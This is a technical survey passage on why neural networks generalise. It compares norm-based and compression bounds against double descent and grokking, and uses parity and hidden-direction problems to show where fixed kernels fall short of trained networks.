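We can use the growth that Nagarajan and Kolter measured to estimate how the Sobolev bound changes with $n$. Suppose again that the product of spectral norms grows in proportion to $n$, and that every layer has a spectral norm above 1. As shown earlier, the Sobolev factor of a layer is $\eta_1^\alpha\prod_i(\eta_1/\eta_i)^{1/2}$, where $\eta_1$ is the largest singular value and $\alpha$ is the excess smoothness. If all the singular values in each layer grow at the same rate, the ratios stay fixed and the product over the layers grows only as $n^\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the bound then falls as $n^{-0.45}$,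 close to the test error's rate of $n^{-0.43}$.

This good result depends on every singular value growing. If $q$ singular values in each layer stay fixed while the rest grow, the product gains a factor of $n^{q/2}$. With one such value per layer, the bound grows as $n^{0.05}$, and with three it grows as $n^{1.05}$, faster than the product-of-norms bounds. Training tends to lower the rank of weight matrices, so many values probably lag behind the rest. In the square-integrable version, the determinant factor $1/\sqrt{|\det W|}$ instead falls whenever singular values grow, potentially much faster than the test error, while the error from smoothing, which the theorem leaves out, can grow.

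Zhang and Louis describe a way to check a measure without new data. In networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signal inside the network, multiplying the weights by a constant often leaves the function unchanged. They prove that training such networks with an exponentially rising learning rate and a matching weight decay gives the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. The earlier examples with $W=2I$ suggest that larger weights hardly change the Sobolev factor if the spectral norm is at least 1, but shrink the factor in the square-integrable bound enormously, even though the predictions are identical. Neither theorem covers normalisation layers as it stands, so this is a reason for caution about using the determinant alone as a measure, not a counterexample to the bounds.

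## Double descent and grokking

A complexity measure that explains generalisation should track test error when only model size or training time changes. Double descent and grokking are hard cases because in both, test error changes greatly while training error stays near zero. In double descent, test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows further. In grokking, test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

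### Test error that falls twice

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) introduced the term double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with a sum of $N$ waves of random frequency, training only the coefficients. When many sets of coefficients fitted the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As $N$ grows, this model approaches a Gaussian kernel machine.

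As $N$ increased, test error fell and then rose to a peak at $N=10{,}000$, where the model had no predictive ability. It then fell below its earlier minimum. The norm of the coefficients peaked at the same $N$, and the kernel machine had lower test error than the model at every finite $N$.

Networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, behaved the same way. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each pair of example and class, or about 50 hidden neurons. By the same count, a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet, so many image classifiers may have too few parameters to reach the peak.

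Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to a falling norm. A larger class contains more functions that fit the data, so the smallest norm among them can be lower. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the norm was about 695 with 40 random ReLU features and 159 with 4,000. They also prove that, for labels without noise, the error of an interpolating function in the Gaussian RKHS is at most $Ae^{-B(n/\log n)^{1/d}}$ times the sum of its norm and the true function's norm. This bound supports choosing a small norm, but in high dimensions it hardly improves with more data, just as the lower bound on the norm with noisy labels hardly grows.

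In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same curve in larger networks. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with 15% of the labels wrong. Test error peaked near the width at which the network first became able to fit the training set. Label noise, data augmentation and extra examples all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. As a result, for some sizes of a translation network, training on 18,000 sentences gave a worse test loss than training on 4,000. Without label noise, the peak on CIFAR-10 became a plateau, but a peak remained on CIFAR-100.

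Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that test error peaks when the training set is about as large as the largest one the training procedure can fit. They point out that Rademacher complexity cannot be used to locate the peak, because it depends on neither the true labels nor the training procedure. This objection applies to the complexity of an architecture, but not to the norm of the trained function, which depends on both the labels and the training procedure.

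### Least squares with 100 examples

Linear regression is simple enough that we can compare the norm with the whole double-descent curve. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, analysed least squares with Gaussian inputs for finite samples. Suppose there are $n=100$ examples whose $p$ input coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The labels are $y=X\beta+\xi$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $\xi$ is noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $p>n$, we take the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean norm that fits the labels, which gradient descent from zero converges to.

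In both cases the estimate is $X^+y$, where $X^+$ is the pseudoinverse, so the noise $\xi$ adds $v=X^+\xi$ to the weights. On a new input $x$ this changes the prediction by $x\cdot v$, whose mean square is $\|v\|^2$ because the coordinates of $x$ are independent with variance 1. The variance part of the error is therefore the squared norm of the fitted noise in the RKHS of the linear kernel.

For $p>n$, averaging over the noise gives $\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top)^{-1}$. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $(XX^\top)^{-1}$ is one over the squared distance from the $i$-th row of $X$ to the span of the other rows. Those $n-1$ rows leave $p-n+1$ free directions, so the squared distance is a sum of that many squared normal variables, and its reciprocal averages $1/(p-n-1)$. Adding up the $n$ entries, and exchanging rows and columns for the case $p<n$, gives

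$$\mathbb E\|v\|^2=\frac{\sigma^2\,n}{p-n-1}\ \ (p>n+1),\qquad \mathbb E\|v\|^2=\frac{\sigma^2\,p}{n-p-1}\ \ (p<n-1).$$

At $p=100$, each row has only one direction outside the span of the other rows. One row usually lies almost in that span, so fitting its noise takes very large weights. *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling* (2026) traces a peak in boosted decision trees to the same cause, directions with small eigenvalues that amplify label noise.

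The next table adds the norm-ball bound for pure-noise labels ($\beta=0$) and absolute-error loss. The inputs have average squared length $p$, so twice the complexity is about $2\|v\|\sqrt{p/n}$.

| Parameters | Variance part of the error | Twice the complexity | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.0\,\sigma^2$ | $1.4\,\sigma$ | $0.57\,\sigma$ |
| 90 | $10\,\sigma^2$ | $6.0\,\sigma$ | $2.4\,\sigma$ |
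| 110 | $11\,\sigma^2$ | $7.0\,\sigma$ | $2.8\,\sigma$ |
| 200 | $1.0\,\sigma^2$ | $2.8\,\sigma$ | $1.1\,\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $0.11\,\sigma^2$ | $2.1\,\sigma$ | $0.84\,\sigma$ |

Here, unlike the weight norms of the previous section, the norm gives a bound that rises and falls with the gap, staying about 2.5 times as large. The bound is still too loose to be useful. As $p$ grows, the harm from fitting noise goes to zero, but the bound levels off at $2\sigma$, while a model that always predicts zero has an error of only $0.8\sigma$.

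The same formula explains why more data can hurt. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect by fixing the dimension and varying the number of examples. With 110 parameters, the variance part rises from $0.85\sigma^2$ for 50 examples to $11\sigma^2$ for 100.

The match between norm and error depends on the inputs having equal variance in every direction. In the earlier regression example with 100,000 low-variance coordinates, the fitted noise had a squared norm of $10\sigma^2$ but added only $0.01\sigma^2$ to the error. Equal variances also make the second descent less impressive than it looks, because with $p>n$ the shortest solution misses a share $1-n/p$ of the squared signal, which is 90% at 1,000 parameters. The equal-variance example explains the peak, but large models beat small ones only if the extra features help to capture the signal.

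### The peak comes from a single fit

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, compared the predictions of individual networks with averaged predictions from the same architecture. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, so the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of one tenth and has a loss of $\log 10\approx2.30$. Near the double descent peak, networks trained by stochastic gradient descent had an average test loss of 8.66. Averaging the predicted probabilities of networks sampled by eight runs of noisy gradient descent, which approximates Bayesian inference, gave a loss of 2.30. With 20% label noise, the averaged predictions also had no pronounced peak in test loss.

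A measure that depends only on the architecture therefore cannot explain the peak. Linear regression behaves similarly, because averaging over a Gaussian posterior gives ridge regression, whose penalty keeps the weights from growing very large at the interpolation threshold.

Double descent can also occur over training time. In some runs with label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues saw the test error of a large network fall, rise and fall again. They attribute this to the network fitting more examples as it trains longer. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* instead attributes it to different parts of the network learning at different times, each contributing its own U-shaped curve. Rescaling the step sizes to align these curves improves the result of early stopping. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) finds that the effect needs label noise above a critical level.

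Early stopping also usually removes the peak in test error that appears as model size grows, though Nakkiran and colleagues found an exception on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) gives early stopping as a possible reason why double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models.

The Sobolev bound for networks cannot produce a second descent in width, at least with the smoothed Leaky ReLU that Hashimoto and colleagues used, because the activation factor grows exponentially with width.

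### Accuracy that arrives late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the missing entries of tables such as division modulo 97. Each number was an abstract symbol, so the network had to work out the arithmetic from the examples. The network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, trained on half of the division table's 9,312 entries.

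Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy, measured on the other half of the table, hardly moved for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On a table of permutations, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. The networks never generalised on some operations, such as $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table.

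### Weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay in generalisation to the size of the weights. As a function of the weight norm, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network that starts with large weights can fit the training data at once, but it generalises only after its norm has gradually fallen to where test loss is lowest. They used this explanation to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it on arithmetic tables.

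A linear model can do the same. Suppose a model with 125 parameters is trained on 100 noiseless examples, and the true weights have length 1. Gradient descent starts from random weights of squared length 500, with a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of $10^{-5}$. The training error falls below 0.001 within about 2,000 steps, but the test error is still near 100. The data don't determine the weights in 25 directions, where only weight decay shrinks the initial weights, by a factor of $1-10^{-6}$ per step. The test error therefore takes about 2.4 million steps to fall below 1, the error of always predicting zero. It ends near 0.2.

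Doubling the weight decay halves this delay, and without weight decay the test error never improves. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a similar rule for networks, in which the delay depends on how fast regularisation closes the gap between the norm of a memorising solution and that of a more structured one. If weight decay is too weak, grokking doesn't occur within a practical training budget, and if it is too strong, the network never memorises the data.

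Other evidence is less favourable. Power and colleagues used Adam without weight decay in their million-step run, so weight decay cannot be necessary for grokking, although it more than halved the data needed in other runs. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests the idea of a critical norm. In ordinary training, grokking happened at nearly the same norm each time. Holding the norm at various multiples of that value throughout training changed how long grokking took, but the norm did not act as a fixed threshold.

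### Feature learning

Kumar and colleagues (2024) proposed a competing explanation, in which the network first behaves like a kernel machine with its initial tangent kernel, which is enough to memorise the training set, and only later learns useful features. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) supports this view with a measure of how evenly a network's internal representation spreads over its directions. In 30 runs that controlled for the weight norm, a collapse of this measure, not a change in the norm, preceded generalisation. This is evidence that the representation matters, though it doesn't show that the collapse causes generalisation.

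Power and colleagues also found structure in networks that had generalised. After training on modular addition, the output weights of the symbols lay roughly on a circle, and such structure was clearer with weight decay. The two explanations are compatible, since weight decay could push a network towards better features.

Feature learning cannot explain every case of grokking either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes. They also induced it on arithmetic data by adding input dimensions that contain spurious information. The linear example above has fixed features, and its delay comes entirely from the slow decay of its initial weights.

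### What a kernel norm can say about timing

In the linear example, the norm tracks the drop in test error well. The squared norm falls from about 101 to 0.8 as the test error falls from 100 to 0.2, and twice the complexity falls from 22 to 2.0. But 2.0 is still above the absolute error of always predicting zero, which is 0.8, so the bound never certifies that the model has learned anything, even though its final absolute error is about 0.36. The norm also doesn't predict when the test error will fall. Two runs with different weight decay pass through the same norms at different times, so a forecast also needs the rate of decay.

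Whether $y^\top H^{-1}y$ can track grokking in a network depends on which kernel one uses. With the initial tangent kernel, it is fixed before training and cannot change when the network groks. If one instead recomputes the kernel from the current weights, a sharp fall in $y^\top H^{-1}y$ would suggest that the features had come to suit the labels. This would not directly give a valid bound, because the norm-ball argument requires a kernel chosen independently of the data. Training the kernel on one part of the data and computing the bound on another would fix this, but the fall would still only detect the change as it happened.

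### Wilson's case that none of this is mysterious

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent and benign overfitting are neither specific to neural networks nor beyond existing theory. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) supports the first point by listing related work going back to 1989. For the second, Wilson recommends a large class of functions with a soft preference for simple ones, such as a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient. This polynomial gives a straight line when the data are linear, but it can also fit pure noise.

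The matching guarantee assigns each function $h$ in a countable class a prior weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ satisfies

$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h))+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the prior gives shorter descriptions more weight, $\log(1/P(h))$ is roughly the number of bits needed to store the model, times $\log 2$. Wilson cites a PAC-Bayes refinement of this bound that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%. Getting 16.6% from the simple formula, with 50,000 examples and no training errors, would require compressing the model to about 4,000 bits. Random labels rule out such compression because, whatever the prior, any function that fits 50,000 random ten-class labels almost certainly has $\log(1/P(h))$ of about $50{,}000\log10$. The bound is then 1.07, which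 is correctly vacuous.

Wilson explains double descent by saying that larger networks past the threshold fit equally well but compress better. He also uses the effective dimension, $\sum_i\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+a)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the loss's second-derivative matrix and $a$ is a constant. It rises and then falls with width in his ResNet-18 experiment. In the least-squares example, however, the norm is a better guide, because the effective dimension of $X^\top X$ with $a=10$ increases from about 73 at 100 parameters to 99 at 1,000, although the variance drops greatly.

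Wilson's argument does not cover grokking, but the formula can be applied to it. Before the jump, the division network is wrong on almost all of the unseen half of the table, so a valid bound on its error over the whole table must be at least about 0.5. After the jump, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits would have a bound of 0.27. The smaller compressed size would lower the bound, but like the kernel norm, the bound does not predict when the jump will happen.

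The main objection to the formula as an explanation comes from *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, which argues that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the model. Compression bounds are tight only if models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data. Wilson responds with the empirical observation that real data and trained networks both tend to have short descriptions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes a related objection, that a soft preference cannot guarantee against overfitting unless it suits the problem. Neither objection makes the bound wrong, but both leave open why training finds compressible networks on natural data.

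Wilson also overstates the difference between these bounds and Rademacher complexity, which he says penalises the size of the whole class. When the norm-ball bound is applied to every radius at once, as in the first section, it depends on the norm of the trained function, so it too expresses a soft preference for functions of small norm. The countable bound also limits deviations equally in both directions, so it fails on Nagarajan and Kolter's mirrored examples for any prior chosen in advance.

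## Tasks that trained networks learn and fixed kernels do not

A fixed kernel determines which functions have a small norm independently of the labels. A network whose weights move during training can adapt to the labels by learning features. Parity functions are the simplest example of how much this can matter.

A parity function takes a string of bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and returns the product of a few of them. With 100 bits, one three-bit parity is $x_7x_{20}x_{81}$, and the other 97 bits do not affect the label. There are 161,700 ways to choose the three bits. On random inputs, a wrong choice gives the right label half of the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 27 examples, the expected number of wrong choices left is about 0.001. Finding the right three bits therefore takes few examples, although it may take a long search.

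### The counting argument

After $n$ examples, a kernel method predicts with a function $f=\sum_i c_ik(\cdot,x_i)$. This function lies in the span $W$ of the $n$ functions $k(\cdot,x_i)$, which has at most $n$ dimensions. The labels only determine which function in $W$ is chosen.

Averaged over uniformly random inputs, the product of two different parities is zero and the square of each is 1. The $N$ parities $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_N$ are therefore perpendicular unit vectors. Let $u_1,\dots,u_m$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span $W$, with $m\le n$. The share of $\varphi_j$ that functions in $W$ can capture is $\sum_i\langle u_i,\varphi_j\rangle^2$. Adding up over all parities gives

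$$\sum_{j=1}^N\sum_{i=1}^m\langle u_i,\varphi_j\rangle^2=\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^N\langle u_i,\varphi_j\rangle^2\le\sum_{i=1}^m\|u_i\|^2\le n,$$

because the squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions never add up to more than its squared length. On average, $W$ captures at most a share $n/N$ of a parity. With 1,617 examples and three-bit parities on 100 bits, that is 1%, so the average squared error is at least 0.99. Always predicting zero gives 1.

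*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) contains a proof of a more general version, and Hsu traces the idea to Barron's 1993 work. To guarantee a squared error of at most $\epsilon$ on every $k$-bit parity, a kernel method needs at least $(1-\epsilon)\binom dk$ examples. In our case, with $\epsilon=0.1$, it needs at least 145,530.

The proof requires only that the kernel be chosen without seeing the labels, so it covers tangent kernels of every depth and architecture. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) applies the same bound to networks with $q$ frozen random neurons, whose outputs lie in a space of at most $q$ dimensions.

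Choosing the inputs in advance does not help a kernel method either. Suppose we ask for the labels of the 100 strings that contain a single $-1$. Each label is $-1$ exactly when that bit belongs to the parity, so the 100 labels determine the target. Given the same labels, a kernel method captures at most 0.06% of the target, averaged over the possible targets.

The argument is about squared error, but a classifier only has to get the sign right. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) describes a related result for the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, on a parity problem with a different input distribution. On that problem, any kernel method whose dimension and norm grow only polynomially with the number of bits has a loss of at least $\tfrac13$, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

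### What gradient descent does with parities

A small network can compute a parity. For two bits, $(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2=4x_1x_2$, so two neurons with a squaring activation are enough. Training has to find these weights when the input also contains other bits.

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a form of stochastic gradient descent can learn $k$-sparse parities. Their two-layer network has $2^{\Theta(k)}$ neurons with activation $z^k$. Each update uses only the signs of the gradient's coordinates and ignores coordinates below a threshold. The threshold removes the irrelevant bits, and weight decay shrinks their initial weights. The method needs about $d^{k-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, while a fixed kernel needs about $d^k/k!$. For constant $k$, the proven advantage is a factor of about $d$.

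Gradient descent also has limits. The statistical query model describes algorithms that see the data only through approximate averages, and such algorithms need about $d^k$ queries to find a $k$-bit parity. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that this is little better than searching through all the subsets. Kernels and networks both fail when the parity can involve any number of bits, a class that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomially many steps, as *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out.

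Experiments on small parities show the difference clearly. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* compares a four-layer tangent kernel with a two-layer ReLU network of 512 neurons, trained with Adam on the same examples. The table gives their squared errors on new inputs, next to the smallest error the counting argument allows. Because the tangent kernel treats all bits alike, this limit holds for each parity separately when the error is averaged over training sets.

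| Bits | Bits in the parity | Examples | Limit from counting | Tangent kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

In the second row there are more examples than three-bit parities, so counting no longer rules anything out, but the kernel still does badly.

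The kernel does better than the network on smooth targets. For low-frequency cosines in one dimension, with 5,000 examples, the kernel's error was about $10^{-11}$ and the network's about $10^{-7}$. A function that a small network can represent may still be hard to learn. A network with $L$ layers of two neurons can compute a sawtooth with $2^{L-1}$ teeth, whose squared Sobolev norm of order 1 grows as $4^L$. Gradient descent did not find it in any run with $L$ above about 5, whatever the width, optimiser or activation, and the networks ended up predicting a constant.

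### Functions of a few hidden directions

Parities are artificial. In a more natural problem, the label depends on a few unknown combinations of the inputs, for instance $f^*(x)=g(u\cdot x)$ for an unknown direction $u$. If the inputs vary equally in all $d$ directions, a kernel that treats all directions alike needs more than $d^\ell$ examples to learn the degree-$\ell$ part of $f^*$, as in the high-dimensional results on fitting noise. For a polynomial of degree 4 in 100 dimensions, this is about $10^8$ examples.

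Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, show how one gradient step can get around this. Let $f^*$ be a polynomial of degree $p$ that depends on $r$ hidden directions. If the network starts with output zero, the gradient for neuron $j$ is approximately

$$-\frac{2a_j}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,Hw_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's output weight and $H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of $f^*$. Since $f^*$ changes only along the hidden directions, $Hw_j$ is a combination of them. Damian and colleagues choose the step size and weight decay so that the first step erases the initial weights, which leaves every neuron pointing into the hidden subspace. They then train only the output layer, which is a kernel method in $r$ dimensions instead of $d$.

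The whole procedure takes about $d^2r+dr^p$ examples. With one hidden direction, $d=100$ and $p=4$, that is about $10^4$, ignoring constants. In an experiment with 10 dimensions, the target was half quadratic and half quartic. The trained network learned both halves, while the tangent kernel learned only the quadratic half. Once the network has found the hidden directions, the number of examples needed to learn a new function of them does not depend on $d$.

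The theorem requires $H$ to have rank $r$, so that the second derivatives reveal all the hidden directions. The cubic $z^3-3z$, where $z$ is the input's component along a single direction, violates this condition because its second derivative averages to zero. Damian and colleagues proved that without the condition, any method that uses only correlations with the labels needs about $d^{p/2}$ examples, if one treats sampling noise as worst-case error.

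Later work showed that ordinary gradient descent is not limited to correlations. When a network takes two steps on the same example, the second step passes the label through the derivative of the activation, so the update can contain powers of the label. The square of $z^3-3z$ does correlate with $z^2$, which reveals the direction. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) used this in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* to prove that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of one direction from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiment on this cubic, a network that reused one batch reached a low test error with about $d$ examples, while one that saw each example once had not found the direction after about $d^2$.

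*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that about $d$ examples also suffice for targets with several hidden directions. Repeated gradient steps amplify these directions relative to the sampling noise, but too many steps align every neuron with the strongest one, so training of the first layer has to stop at an intermediate time. The proof assumes that the layers are trained one after the other, and it excludes targets in which some directions become visible only after the network has learned others. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) proves that if a single hidden direction has only $k$ nonzero coordinates, the number of examples needed can depend on $k$ instead of $d$. This result holds for a modified gradient method and a range of $k$ below $\sqrt d$.

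### Why kernels do well on some images

Kernel machines classify handwritten digits with an error of just over 1%, so real images cannot be as hard for them as parities. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this by the way image data vary. Suppose the label depends on $d_0$ of the $d$ directions, and the inputs vary more in those directions, with a variance $r^2$ times as large as in the others. The kernel then behaves as if the dimension were

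$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max\big(d_0,\;d/r^2\big).$$

For $d=1{,}024$ and $d_0=16$, the effective dimension is 1,024 when the variances are equal and 16 when their ratio is 64. Learning a quadratic function takes on the order of a million examples in the first case and 256 in the second.

In photographs, most of the variation is in coarse, low-frequency patterns, and the labels depend mainly on these patterns too. To test the effect of this, Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the fine detail of Fashion-MNIST images, in both the training and test sets. On the original images, a two-layer network and the corresponding kernels had similar accuracy. As the noise grew, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's. The same happened on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the coarse patterns with random noise of the same covariance, so that only the fine detail carried information about the label.

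On unmodified CIFAR-10, the gap between fixed kernels and trained networks has narrowed as kernels became more elaborate. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) found a way to compute the tangent kernel of convolutional networks exactly. The kernel of an 11-layer network with pooling reached 77% accuracy, about 10 points above the best earlier fixed kernel and 5 to 6 points below the corresponding finite network without data augmentation or batch normalisation. Damian and colleagues put the gap between kernels and a well-regularised deep network at more than 20 points.

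Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, raised the figure to 91.2% by enlarging the training set 20-fold with altered copies. The ResNet-18 in Goldblum and colleagues' rank experiments reached 94.66%. Adlam and colleagues also fitted kernels to up to five million synthetic images, for which the kernel matrix alone takes up about 100 terabytes. The test loss fell as a power of the number of examples, and it fell faster for the more elaborate kernels. Their best accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, was 44.7%.

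These kernels take a long time to compute because they have so much structure. Computing a Gaussian kernel for CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute on one graphics processor and gives an error of about 40%. The best convolutional kernel takes about 300 hours and gives an error of about 10%. Its structure comes from network architectures that people had already tuned on the same dataset, so these results do not quite show what a kernel chosen before seeing any labels can do.

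Kernels can still match small networks on easier images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than fully connected networks and LeNets when an attacker altered the images, particularly on Fashion-MNIST. In one two-class Fashion-MNIST task, kernel ridge regression was 0.8 points more accurate on unaltered images.

### What this does to norm-based bounds

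The counting argument has a counterpart for RKHS norms. Let $R_j$ be the norm of the parity $\varphi_j$ in the RKHS of some kernel with $k(x,x)\le B^2$, and let $m_j$ be the average of $\varphi_j(x)\,k(\cdot,x)$ over random inputs. By the reproducing property, $\langle f,m_j\rangle$ is the average of $f(x)\varphi_j(x)$ for every $f$ in the space. Taking $f=\varphi_j$ gives $1\le R_j\|m_j\|$. Because the parities are perpendicular, the $\|m_j\|^2$ add up to at most the average of $k(x,x)$, and so

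$$\sum_{j=1}^N\frac1{R_j^2}\le\sum_{j=1}^N\|m_j\|^2\le B^2.$$

At most $r^2$ of the parities can therefore have $R_jB\le r$. The norm-ball bound $2RB/\sqrt n$ is below 1 only if $RB<\sqrt n/2$, which at most $n/4$ parities can satisfy. With 10,000 examples, that is at most 2,500 of the 161,700 parities.

If the kernel treats all bits alike, every three-bit parity has the same norm, and $RB$ is at least $\sqrt{161{,}700}\approx402$. The bound is at least 8 with 10,000 examples and stays vacuous up to about 647,000 examples. Learning the parity only approximately helps little, because a function that gets every label right with margin $\gamma$ has an average product of at least $\gamma$ with the parity, so its norm divided by $\gamma$ has the same lower limit.

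The Sobolev bound of Hashimoto and colleagues is a norm-ball bound in one fixed space on the inputs, so it cannot be smaller than the bound for the network's actual norm in that space. Sobolev kernels depend only on the distance between inputs, so they treat all bits alike, and the figure of 402 applies however the inputs are scaled. The true value can be much larger. With an excess smoothness of $\tfrac12$ and inputs of $\pm1$, $RB\approx46{,}000$, and the bound is vacuous below about 8 billion examples. This holds for any network that computes the parity, even one with orthogonal weights, because the other factors in the bound must then be larger.

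The parameter-space kernel that Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in 2026 removes one part of the problem, because the $L^2$ norm ignores derivatives and so is no larger for a parity than for a smooth function of the same size. But the resulting bound is still the norm-ball bound for a Gaussian kernel on the inputs, which is also fixed and treats all bits alike. If the smoothed network computes a three-bit parity, the product of the network's norm and the norm of the smoothing density is again at least 402.

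### Kernels that adapt to the labels

One reply is that the kernel need not be fixed. Recursive feature machines, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues described in 2024, learn a kernel without any neural network. They start from the Laplacian kernel and replace the distance between inputs with $\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M(x-z)}$, where $M$ is at first the identity. After fitting the labels, they compute the gradient of the fitted function at each training input, set

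$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top,$$

and fit again with the new kernel, several times over. If the target is $g(u\cdot x)$, its gradient always points along $u$. Once the fit is good enough, $M$ is close to a multiple of $uu^\top$, and the kernel compares inputs only along the direction that matters. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported state-of-the-art accuracy on tabular data, and found that the first-layer weights of trained networks emphasise much the same directions as $M$.

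In 2021, Long studied the tangent kernel computed from a network's trained weights, using two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For some architectures, a support vector machine with this kernel was much more accurate than one with the tangent kernel from the initial weights. So at least part of what these networks learn is a better kernel.

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) shows that a model trained with a very small learning rate has the form $\sum_ia_iK(x,x_i)+b$, where $K$ adds up the tangent kernel along the path the weights follow in training. Domingos concludes that deep networks may not discover new representations. But the path depends on the labels and, as Domingos remarks, the coefficients $a_i$ depend on the input $x$. The predictions therefore don't lie in an $n$-dimensional space fixed in advance, which is why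 a network can learn parities that no fixed kernel can.

As with grokking, a kernel that depends on the labels does not give a valid norm-ball bound. Suppose a network $f$ with outputs $\pm1$ has memorised random labels, and define $k(x,z)=f(x)f(z)$. This is a valid kernel with $B=1$, and $f$ has norm 1 in its RKHS. With 10,000 examples, the bound would limit the gap to about 0.06, but the true gap is 0.5. The complexity is now all in the choice of kernel, so a valid bound has to account for that choice.

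Sometimes the number of candidate kernels is small. For three-bit parities on 100 bits, we can use one kernel for each set of three bits, equal to 1 if two inputs agree on those bits and 0 otherwise. Under the kernel for its own three bits, a parity has norm $\sqrt8$, because it equals $\pm1$ on each of the eight patterns of those bits. Splitting the 5% failure probability across all 161,700 kernels raises the confidence term only from 0.04 to 0.08 at 10,000 examples. The bound on the generalisation gap is then 0.14, and it falls below 1 once there are about 200 examples.

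The analysis by Damian and colleagues also requires more examples for a network, because both stages of training use the same data and the features therefore depend on the examples that the output layer fits. Using fresh examples for the second stage reduces the number required from $d^2r+dr^p$ to $d^2r+r^p$. For $d=100$, $r=5$ and $p=4$, the second term drops from 62,500 to 625. They think a more careful analysis could remove the extra factor of $d$ without fresh data.

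We know in advance what form the useful kernels take for parities and hidden directions. But the final tangent kernel of a deep network trained on photographs depends on all the weights, so counting every kernel that training could reach brings us back to the original problem of measuring the size of the class of networks.
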